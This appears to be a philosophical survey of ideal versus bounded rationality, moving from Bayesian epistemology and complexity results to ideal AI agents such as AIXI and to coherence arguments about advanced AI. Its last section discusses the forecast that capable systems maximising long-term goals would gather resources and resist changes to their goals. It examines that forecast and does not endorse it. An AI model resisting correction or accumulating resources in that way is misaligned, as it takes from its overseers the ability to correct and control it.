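Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, goes further and argues that the ideal norms do apply to human beings, who break them. She relies on a standard account in which "ought" picks out the best of the possibilities that remain once the speaker treats certain circumstances as fixed. Suppose Kerry has library books due at six o'clock. She ought to return them by six. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules, because more circumstances are treated as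 fixed in the second. In the same way, a person ought never to lose any of her evidence, but given that she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. The meaning of "can" also depends on what is treated as fixed. Someone may be able to grasp her ankles from a backbend in the sense that her skeleton permits it, but unable to in the sense that she would fall over if she tried today. On this account, the first premise of the argument holds only if "ought" and "can" are used with the same limits fixed, and the "ought" of ideal rationality is used with no mental limits fixed.

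Carr also shows that, in the everyday sense of "ought", people sometimes ought to do what they cannot do. People with a delusion called somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their own limbs belongs to somebody else. When they see proof that it is theirs, they invent elaborate stories about whose it is. They seem unable to believe the truth, yet they are a standard example of irrationality.

Another complaint is that such a standard is pointless because it calls both a careful scientist and a conspiracy theorist irrational. Carr reports a related argument about political ideals from the economist Amartya Sen, who points out that a hiker can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. Carr answers that rationality may have back-up rules, as a library does. A borrower who misses the deadline must pay a fine, and one who hasn't paid it must answer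 the collection agency's calls. Back-up rules explain how a standard can still guide people who have already broken it. But nobody could derive the fine from the rule that books are due at six, and Carr accepts that the ideal rules do not by themselves rank the states that fall short of the ideal.

In small problems, the ideal gives a correct answer against which people's errors can be measured. Kahneman and Tversky told several hundred people about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness, who identifies cab colours correctly 80 per cent of the time in tests, says that the cab was blue. The most common estimate of the probability that the cab was blue was 80 per cent. The chance that a cab is blue and the witness calls it blue is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and the chance that it is green and he calls it blue is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17.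 By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cab was blue is therefore 0.12 ÷ 0.29, or about 41 per cent, so an answer of 60 per cent is a smaller mistake than an answer of 80.

This measurement assumes that people were solving the problem the experimenters had in mind. In a similar experiment, participants had to judge whether a description fitted an engineer or a lawyer, and tended to ignore how many of each there were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this tendency disappeared when participants drew the descriptions blindly from an urn and so could see that the selection was random. The ideal answer is a good measure of error only after we have checked how the person understood the question.

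### Professor Procrastinate and the second best

People who try to get closer to an ideal can make things worse. Economists know this as the problem of the second best, from a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. It yields the following argument against using the ideal agent as a target:

1. The ideal is best when an agent meets all of its requirements together.
2. A limited agent cannot meet all of them.
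3. When an agent fails one requirement, meeting more of the others can make her worse off.
4. Therefore, the ideal does not tell a limited agent which way to move.

The best-known example comes from Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be the worst outcome. If he declined, the editor would find somebody else. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline, although he also ought to accept *and write*.

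Their opponents reply that he ought to accept, because he could write the review, and his laziness should not release him from a duty. This reply does not help the defender of ideal rationality, because it relies on Procrastinate being able to write the review if he chose to, and nobody can become logically omniscient by choosing to. If the commuter fills in the whole table as the ideal agent does, but without its speed, she will miss her train, and nobody can answer that she should have calculated instantly.

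Bringing one credence in line with the ideal can make a person's credences incoherent. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, but someone has 0.8 and 0.2. If she corrects the first to 0.7 and leaves the second alone, one credence is ideal, but the two add up to 0.9. A bookmaker can then make a Dutch book against her, which was impossible before the correction.

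The philosopher Julia Staffel answers the objection in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), drawing on work with Glauber De Bona. She accepts that not every step towards coherence helps, but argues that suitable steps reliably do. The person with credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain can become more coherent in several ways.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
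|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

If she moves straight toward the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, she becomes more accurate whether or not it rains, and her sure loss shrinks, even if she stops halfway. If she instead raises only her credence in rain until the two sum to 1, she becomes fully coherent but much less accurate if the day is dry.

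For squared error, the reason is geometrical. Each set of credences can be treated as a point. Let c be her present credences, p the nearest coherent ones, and w the truth values in some possible world. Every point on the line from p to w is also coherent, so the angle at p between c and w must be at least 90 degrees. Otherwise, some point on that line would be nearer to c than p is. Each step from c straight towards p therefore also brings her closer to w, whichever world is actual.

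This removes the objection to approximate coherence as a target, provided that the agent can find the right direction. She can do so for two claims about the weather, but not for a remote digit of pi, because she would have to know the digit already. For many connected claims, no known method is fast in every case even at checking whether her credences are coherent.

Distance from the ideal is also a poor guide to coherence. Carr describes Staffel as holding that one set of credences is better than another if it is at least as close to the ideal on every claim and closer on some. By that principle, the person who corrected only one of her credences, from 0.8 to 0.7, has improved. She has become more accurate, judged by her evidence, but she is now open to a Dutch book. An agent who cannot reach the ideal may have to choose which of its benefits she wants most.

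### Why approximating Bayes is hard

People who cannot carry out Bayesian calculations exactly might still come close, but two theorems about Bayesian networks limit this hope. These networks describe many uncertain variables by specifying how each one depends directly on a few others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also give fast solutions to a large class of famous problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

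Suppose 100 switches, each on with a probability of 0.5, are wired through simple logic gates to a lamp. The probability that the lamp is lit is the share of the 2¹⁰⁰ switch settings that light it. If this probability is above zero, at least one setting lights the lamp. Anyone who could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore also tell quickly whether any set of logical conditions can be met.

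In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even estimating a probability given some evidence, to within any fixed margin below 0.5, is NP-hard. Answering "0.5" always gets within 0.5 of the true probability, so no fast method can guarantee to do better than that on every network unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. The lamp example shows why. Given that the lamp is lit, one estimates the probability that the first switch is on. If every setting that lights the lamp has this switch on, the true probability is 1, so an estimate within the margin is above 0.5. If every such setting has it off, the estimate is below 0.5. One can therefore fix the switch in the position the estimate favours and move on to the next. After 100 estimates, one has a setting that lights the lamp, if one exists.

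Both theorems are about methods that must work on every network, and many networks are easier. If each variable depends directly on at most one other, the time for exact inference is proportional to the number of variables. More generally, the time depends on how many variables have to be considered together. With 100 yes-or-no variables in overlapping groups of four, the calculation involves roughly 100 × 2⁴ = 1,600 numbers. With groups of 40, it involves about 10¹⁴. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that fast approximation is also possible when there are only a few pieces of evidence and none of the network's probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. The lamp's gates don't meet the condition on probabilities, because each gate's output is certain given its inputs.

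Someone who claims that people approximate Bayesian reasoning has to specify the problems in which they do. Pasnau (2013), in *Epistemology Idealized*, concludes that Bayesian methods are so mathematically complex that ordinary people could not possibly follow them in real cases. He thinks Bayesian theories can at most describe an ideal.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, disagrees, and points to Bayesian psychologists who build the limits into their models. Suppose someone's evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30 per cent likely that it is a birch. She draws a few samples from memory, instead of surveying everything she knows, and gives the most frequent answer. With one sample, she says "pine" 70 per cent of the time. Simon reported the same matching of guesses to probabilities in people predicting random symbols.

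| Samples | How often she says "pine" | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| All the evidence | 100% | 70% |

Taking two more samples raises the decision maker's accuracy by only about 3.4 percentage points. If a right answer is worth 1 and each further sample takes effort worth more than 0.017, she should stop at one sample. So behaviour that looks irrational may come from a rational way of thinking.

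The example assumes, however, that her memory already contains pines and birches in the right proportions. Getting those proportions right is hard when the evidence is complicated, and Dagum and Luby's theorem rules out a fast method that always succeeds. Sampling therefore explains how people could answer easy Bayesian questions with little computation, but not how they could do the same for hard ones.

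### Are bounded norms only conventions?

Pasnau argues against replacing the ideal with norms that people can meet, even though the ideal is so hard to approach. Without an account of what human inquiry should ultimately aim at, he says, philosophers have no way to agree on when a belief is justified, and can only report how English speakers use words such as "know". His model is Aristotle, who held that complete knowledge of a truth includes a demonstration from necessary principles that explain it. Anyone can learn by watching vines that they shed their leaves, but a person who can derive this from the nature of the vine understands it better. Pasnau says that Aristotle's own writings contain no example that meets all the requirements, which makes sense if Aristotle was describing a goal. Pasnau's ideal does not include logical omniscience, because it is the best position open to human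 beings, not the position of a god.

Carr argues against bounded norms on the grounds that they rest on convention and shift with context. She defines a convention as a regularity that helps people coordinate when a different one would have worked equally well. She adopts an account, developed largely by Sinan Dogramaci, on which people call each other rational or irrational to spread reliable ways of forming beliefs, so that they can trust what others tell them. This requires shared rules, and people with limited minds can share only a few.

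Carr's main example is an imaginary mathematician, Fictional Lagrange, who leaps from the basic axioms of arithmetic straight to the theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares (7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). The inference is valid, and an ideal agent could make it. Yet most people would call his belief a lucky guess, although they accept the leap from "p and q" to "p". By ordinary standards he is less rational than his critics, even though he is closer to the ideal. Carr concludes that the accepted set of rules is a convention, since other small sets would have served just as well. She suspects that the same is true of learning from experience. One person might need to see 19 quokkas with black noses, and another 23, before being 80 per cent confident that all quokkas have them. To trust each other's reports, they have to settle on a common standard.

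Bounded standards of rationality shift with context because they depend on which limits count as an excuse. Slow thinking and a small memory usually count, while prejudice and overconfidence do not. Carr finds no principle behind this division. Overconfidence is about as universal as forgetting, and people can improve their memory and their logic with practice. The division also changes easily in conversation, since one can say that a driver's belief is rational *given* his inflated opinion of his skill. Ordinary standards also ignore differences between individuals. A billionaire has a duty to give away more money than other people because he can, but nobody makes allowances for a person who is unusually prone to conspiracy theories. Carr would keep bounded norms, but she thinks that only the ideal is free of these defects and that a full theory of bounded norms needs the ideal as a part.

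The ideal may depend more on convention than this suggests. Logic and the laws of probability do not determine how many quokkas are enough, so two ideal Bayesian agents with different starting credences could also disagree about it. Carr concedes in a footnote that theories that prescribe a single correct set of starting credences might belong partly with the bounded norms. Her criticism clearly doesn't apply to coherence, but coherence is only part of good reasoning. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) argues that ideal theory cannot provide robust norms on its own, because one has to confirm that its central results also hold in other settings.

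### Thorstad's answer

Thorstad replies that bounded rationality does not require the convention-based account. One can instead hold that people should think in whatever way, given their limits, makes their beliefs most accurate or most coherent, or produces the best results. He also denies that standards should ignore individual differences. If one person can think longer and harder than another with little sacrifice, it may be rational for her to do so, just as having more money may make it rational to buy champagne.

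On context, Thorstad proposes holding fixed a person's *cognitive architecture*, the features of her mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the size of her working memory but not the beliefs she currently holds in it. The proposal divides Carr's examples as most people would. Limited speed and storage excuse errors, but overconfidence does not, because the same architecture would have allowed her to reach a more modest view. Thorstad admits that the line is not perfectly sharp, but says the same is true of the line between culpable and innocent ignorance, which most philosophers accept.

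Thorstad's principle is better than either of the two that Carr considers and rejects. Its hardest case is the delusion about limbs. Thorstad counts delusional reasoning as a poor use of an architecture that permits better reasoning. That is plausible for a conspiracy theorist, but if brain damage causes the delusion, the damage looks like a lasting change in the architecture itself. The principle would then excuse the people whom Carr used as a clear example of irrationality. Thorstad could accept this and say that they are ill and not irrational, but he would have to give up some common intuitions.

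Thorstad also distinguishes two ways of using an ideal. Pasnau describes a perfect state and asks how much of it people can reasonably achieve. Thorstad starts with a rule for judging, such as "use the most reliable method available to you", and applies it to a person with a given mind in a given environment. The person who draws one sample from memory is very far from the perfect state of surveying all her evidence, but she may be doing exactly what such a rule requires.

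His later book, *Inquiry under Bounds*, defends a demanding rule of this kind, on which an inquiry is rational only if no alternative would be better, given the person's evidence and limits, and if she responds correctly to the reasons for it. In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, an online discussion of the book, Z Quanbeck objects that hardly anyone meets this standard. A person reading celebrity gossip could nearly always be finding out how to do more good. If so, showing that anchoring gives fairly accurate estimates for little effort doesn't show that using it is rational, because the person may have had no good reason to estimate that quantity at all. Quanbeck suggests recognising several kinds of rationality, so that someone could be rational in pursuing the truth, or her own goals, while wasting her time overall.

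Thorstad doubts that this would make rationality less demanding. Derek Parfit used to eat cold meals and read philosophy while he brushed his teeth, and a purely truth-seeking standard might require everybody to do the same. Thorstad also answers that the difficulty of finding the best option is a problem for many other theories, including those that allow exactly one credence in each claim. He adds that people can often find good options even when they cannot find the best, and that a good option could count as fairly rational if rationality is treated as a matter of degree.

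If he does that, his standard works much like the examiner's marks. Hardly anyone would reach the top of the scale, even though it already allows for human limits, and how far a person fell short would matter more than the fact that she did.

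## Theories of ideal AI agents

Engineers routinely set machines a more demanding standard than Thorstad's, which hardly any person could meet. Ortega and colleagues note that researchers in artificial intelligence usually specify the behaviour they want with an objective function, which the agent must maximise in expectation. Exact maximisation is feasible only for restricted kinds of problem. For example, efficient methods can find the best policy for some environments whose workings the agent knows, but no efficient method is known for finding the exact best policy when the agent has to learn those workings. Practical methods therefore try to approximate the ideal.

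### AIXI

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a gentle introduction to the theory. The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. The agent doesn't know how the environment works and assumes only that some computer program could generate its responses. It considers every such program, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Simple environments therefore start with the most credence, an idea that comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. AIXI's next action is

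argmaxₐ maxₚ Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q).

The sum runs over every program q that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far in response to the agent's past actions. The plan p covers the rest of the agent's life and begins with action a, and V(p, q) is the total reward the plan would bring if q were the environment. AIXI finds the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over all environments that fit its experience and weighted by their simplicity, and takes that plan's first action.

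Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three programs fit the agent's experience and that it has two plans.

| Program | Length in bits | Relative weight | Reward from plan L | Reward from plan R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| q₂ | 5 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| q₃ | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The weighted sum is 46 for L and 30 for R, so the agent starts on L. If it then observes something that q₁ would not have produced, it deletes the first row. If it had known this before choosing, the sums would have been 6 for L and 14 for R. This is the usual expected utility calculation with programs as the states, and deleting a row is the standard rule for updating on evidence.

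The weights limit how many mistakes the agent can make. Suppose the agent only has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, and always chooses the symbol predicted by the remaining programs with the greater combined weight. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight is at most 1 at the start, and the true program is never eliminated, so if that program has ℓ bits, the agent makes at most ℓ mistakes, however long the sequence is.

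AIXI does not have factual omniscience, since it starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment, but its definition makes the other three assumptions. AIXI knows what every program would output, which no computer can work out in general. Its list of possible environments includes every computable one, so it would not overlook the possibility that a moth eats native plants. Its computation is also unlimited. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with the product of two large prime numbers. AIXI could decode it almost at once, because the decoding rule is short and finding the two primes takes only computation. AIXI is an ideal Bayesian agent with a particular set of starting credences.

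Hutter also describes AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only action-choosing programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs a recommended action and an estimate of future reward. Before its first action, AIXItl searches all possible proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward. In every cycle, it runs these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent also uses such estimates, but it tests them by experience instead of requiring a proof.

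AIXItl needs about 2^l × t steps per cycle. If l is only 100 bits, about twelve letters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs, and giving each one a single step would take 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. The search for proofs beforehand normally takes even longer. AIXItl can also miss a program that chooses well but has no short proof of its claims. For any program of useful length, 2^l is the kind of enormous factor that Russell and Subramanian thought would make a comparison between programs mean little.

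### Bad priors

Unlike a predictor, an agent may be unable to recover from a mistake. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent's first action is to choose between two doors. One leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. The left door leads to heaven in one environment, and the right door does in another. Whichever door the agent chooses, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments, so no agent can do well in both.

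Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI can behave badly even when a good policy is available. For any policy that a computer can follow, however foolish, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI stick to it. The prior gives most of its weight to one environment. That environment responds like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation.

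Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the dogmatic prior favours this environment over the ordinary mixture by 100 to 1. If AIXI deviates from the policy, it expects at most 1/101, or about 0.01, per cycle, because it gets nothing unless the ordinary mixture is correct. It will therefore obey a policy that brings 0.02 per cycle, even if another policy would bring 0.9. Experience doesn't correct this, because both hypotheses predict the same observations while the agent obeys, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. Only disobedience could show that there is no hell, and the agent's credences make it far too dangerous to try. I. J. Good's theorem doesn't help because it only covers evidence that can be gathered without putting reward at risk. AIXI will deviate only if it comes to expect less than about 0.01 per cycle from the policy.

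The dogmatic prior is a legitimate simplicity prior because a program's length depends on the programming language, and in a suitable language the program for the hellish environment is very short. For a predictor, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee and conclude that it is optimal only relative to a choice of language. This undermines Hutter's earlier claim that there were strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not include the mixture itself.

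Nobody would deliberately choose a dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter mention that the problem would be smaller if the agent were made to explore more than its credences justify. But exploring is a bad idea in a world that does contain a hell. Nobody has found a language that is the natural choice for measuring simplicity, so an appeal to simplicity alone cannot exclude the bad priors.

### An agent inside its world

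AIXI also makes an assumption that is not among the four, that the agent stands outside the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind and body. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and learns about it only from the screen. Nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A real machine, however, computes with parts that can break or run out of power. Hutter had earlier pointed out that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, before it can learn that it should have recharged.

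In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe what changes when an agent is part of its world. Such an agent has no clean boundary through which it sends actions and receives observations. It is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world. It may have to reason about itself and about successors more intelligent than it is. It is also made of parts that might work against each other.

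The missing boundary makes even a trivial choice difficult. In an example Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent that reasons about its own program can take a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose it becomes certain it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is now true. An agent that compares its options using such statements will take the $5, just as it was certain it would. AIXI avoids this problem because its formula treats every action as available, whatever the rest of the world is like.

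### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a simpler problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A machine uses a deterministic program to choose between a sure payment of 1/2 and a gamble. The gamble pays 1 if the program chooses the sure payment when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

| What the program chooses | Sure payment | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
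| The sure payment | 1/2 | 1 | The gamble |
| The gamble | 1/2 | 0 | The sure payment |

Suppose a machine must choose between a sure payment and a gamble. The gamble is worth 1 if the machine's program chooses the payment and 0 if it chooses the gamble, and the payment is worth something in between. Suppose also that the machine is logically omniscient, so it can work out what its program will choose, and that it always takes the option it knows to be worth more. If its program chooses the payment, the machine knows the gamble is worth more and takes the gamble. If its program chooses the gamble, the machine knows the payment is worth more and takes the payment. Both cases are contradictory, so no such machine can exist. Faster hardware would not help, because the contradiction comes from the machine's knowledge of its own program.

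One solution is to let the machine decide by tossing a coin. Suppose it takes the sure payment with probability p, and the offer depends on a separate run of the program with its own coin tosses. The gamble is then worth p on average. If p is above 1/2, the machine should always gamble, and if p is below 1/2, it should never gamble, so both cases are inconsistent. At p = 1/2, both options are worth 1/2, so the machine has no reason to prefer either and can know its own probabilities without contradicting itself. This works only if the offer cannot depend on the result of the machine's own toss.

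Under bounded inductive rationality, an agent can learn to choose well without a belief about what a rejected gamble would have paid. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and a gamble that pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and correctly predicts a reward of 1/2, so the theory requires the agent to average at least 1/2 in the long run. Because gambling earns nothing, the agent must learn to take the sure payment in nearly every round.

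### Predicting other predictors

The same kind of contradiction limits what two machines can predict about each other. In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), the physicist David Wolpert proved that two devices cannot both be able to answer every yes-or-no question about each other's answers if each can be set up independently of the other. For example, the first device might have to answer "What will the second answer?" and the second "What is the opposite of the first one's answer?" The first is right only if the two answers match, and the second only if they differ, so at least one must be wrong, however fast the devices are. Laplace's demon faces a similar problem if it is part of the universe, since it can't correctly answer "Will your answer to this be no?"

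AIXI has trouble with other agents for a related reason. It considers only environments that a computer program can generate, and AIXI itself is not computable, so it does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding those worlds is not enough. Two players can learn to predict each other if each gives some credence to the other's true policy, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. But if the first player adds the second's policy to the list of policies it considers, its own best policy may change. The second player then has to add that new policy, which may change its own best policy, and so on. A consistent list must already contain the best policies for agents who use that list.

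In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to construct such lists with a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the same device. It avoids contradictions much as the coin toss does in the adversarial offer, by answering at random in borderline cases. Its answers concern probabilities, so they do not conflict with Wolpert's theorem. Wyeth and Hutter think that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. In the limit, a computer can approximate this version better than anyone has shown to be possible for AIXI. They think its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

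Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct change, "joint AIXI", which uses a single mixture to predict both its own actions and its observations, treating both as products of the same world. In the simplest environment they consider, the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions the mixture never settles on this rule, although any person would soon notice it. Their proof relies on an opponent to pick the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself. A corrected version of the mixture does learn every deterministic environment.

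Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with reflective oracles, or with a similar device of their own, and prove that their agents can predict each other consistently. Since these agents have credences about their own actions, they treat each choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two of them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Neyman's automata (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 and 0 if only one defects). If an agent has credence c that the other will choose as it does, its expected payoff is 3c from cooperating and c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − 3c from defecting. It should therefore cooperate if c is above 2/3, whereas in classical game theory it should defect even against an exact copy.

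Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple worlds leads agents to expect such similarities. A world with two copies of one program takes fewer bits to describe than a world with two unrelated programs, so agents initially give it more weight. But there are vastly more worlds of the second kind, so an agent may still need evidence that it is facing a copy. The theory adopts evidential decision theory, whose followers sometimes refuse free information, as in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who thinks this refusal is irrational will not accept these agents as the ideal, even if they cooperate well.

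### Worlds larger than the agent

Embedded versions of AIXI put the agent inside its world but leave its computing power unlimited. Researchers in reinforcement learning have instead started with the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is always bigger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) credits the hypothesis to Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton.

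Suppose an agent has 10 bits of memory, and so 1,024 internal states, in a world of 20 bits. The world has about a million states, so each state of the agent has to stand for about a thousand states of the world on average. Even with perfect senses, the agent could not store all the facts. It has to choose what to remember, and when a different part of the world starts to matter, it has to learn again. On this view, an agent should never finish learning, whereas theories of ideal agents usually describe a best policy that the agent approaches as it learns.

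Earlier work represented the big world hypothesis by capping the agent's memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that such caps may not capture the hypothesis well, and instead has the environment simulate the agent. This limits the agent automatically, because a world must have more capacity than anything it contains. Bigger computers wouldn't close the gap, since they would be part of the world too. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines agency itself as the pursuit of goals with bounded resources in an incompletely specified environment.

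### From coherence to forecasts

Some writers use the ideal to forecast how advanced AI will behave. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent whose choices do not fit expected utility theory can be led into a sure loss.
2. Training and competition remove such losses from more capable systems.
3. An agent whose choices do fit the theory behaves as if it were maximising a utility function.
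4. Therefore, more capable systems will behave more like maximisers of expected utility.

For example, suppose a purchasing system prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 euro for each switch to a supplier it prefers. After three switches, it is back with its original supplier and has spent 3 euros. Its owners would want to correct this. The conclusion matters for safety because a system that maximises almost any long-term goal has reasons to gather resources and to resist changes to that goal.

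In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a version that relies less on self-improvement. He argues that a system so efficient that people can no longer find any waste in its behaviour will look coherent to them.

Critics reply that the conclusion says too little. In 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to all others. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about optimality in general, since one can always devise an objective that a given policy maximises. The claim that a system maximises expected utility therefore gives no basis for prediction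 unless one restricts what the utility can depend on, for instance to money or territory at some later date, and the coherence argument does not supply this restriction. Katja Grace answered in 2021 that the argument can still show a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour without proving that it must result. This is reasonable, but estimating the strength of that pressure requires evidence about how people train and use the systems.

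Elliott Thornley attacked the first premise in 2023, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. Expected utility theory requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. Suppose a system prefers A+ to A but has a gap in its preferences between B and each of them, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, and end up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this sure loss, and still keep the gaps in its preferences, by never taking an option worse than one it has already given up. A defender can say that after the first swap the system acts as if it preferred B to A, so its behaviour has become more like a maximiser's. That is true in this sequence of trades, but the system's preferences have not changed, and it could treat B and A differently in another sequence.

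The second premise leaves out the computation needed to remove inconsistencies. To be safe from every possible sure loss, a system would have to be coherent about everything, including remote digits of pi. But removing an inconsistency is worth the computation only if the inconsistency is likely to cause a loss. A bounded-optimal program could therefore contain many inconsistencies that nobody exploits. More capable systems can remove more of them, but people also give such systems harder problems. The pressure to remove inconsistencies should be strongest in areas like financial trading, where the stakes are easy to measure and rivals look for mistakes.

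The evidence so far is mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, from 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that a single utility function fitted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. This supports the forecast to some extent. But the models had to pick one outcome from each pair, so the test could not easily reveal gaps like those Thornley describes. It also measured the preferences the models stated, not whether they would act on them through a long task.

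*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which does not. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer, and in several settings its share was also larger for more capable models. This is evidence against the view that capable systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. However, the share of variance can rise while both kinds of error shrink, so the finding does not show that capable models are less consistent overall.

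Qian and He measured how far language models fall short of the highest utility, and found a gap in every model they tested. But on mathematics and programming problems, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the gap is the error rate. A model with perfectly coherent goals would also have a gap if it were bad at mathematics. To test the forecast directly, researchers would have to offer models sequences of trades in which inconsistent choices make them lose something they were trained to obtain, and see whether more capable models lose less.
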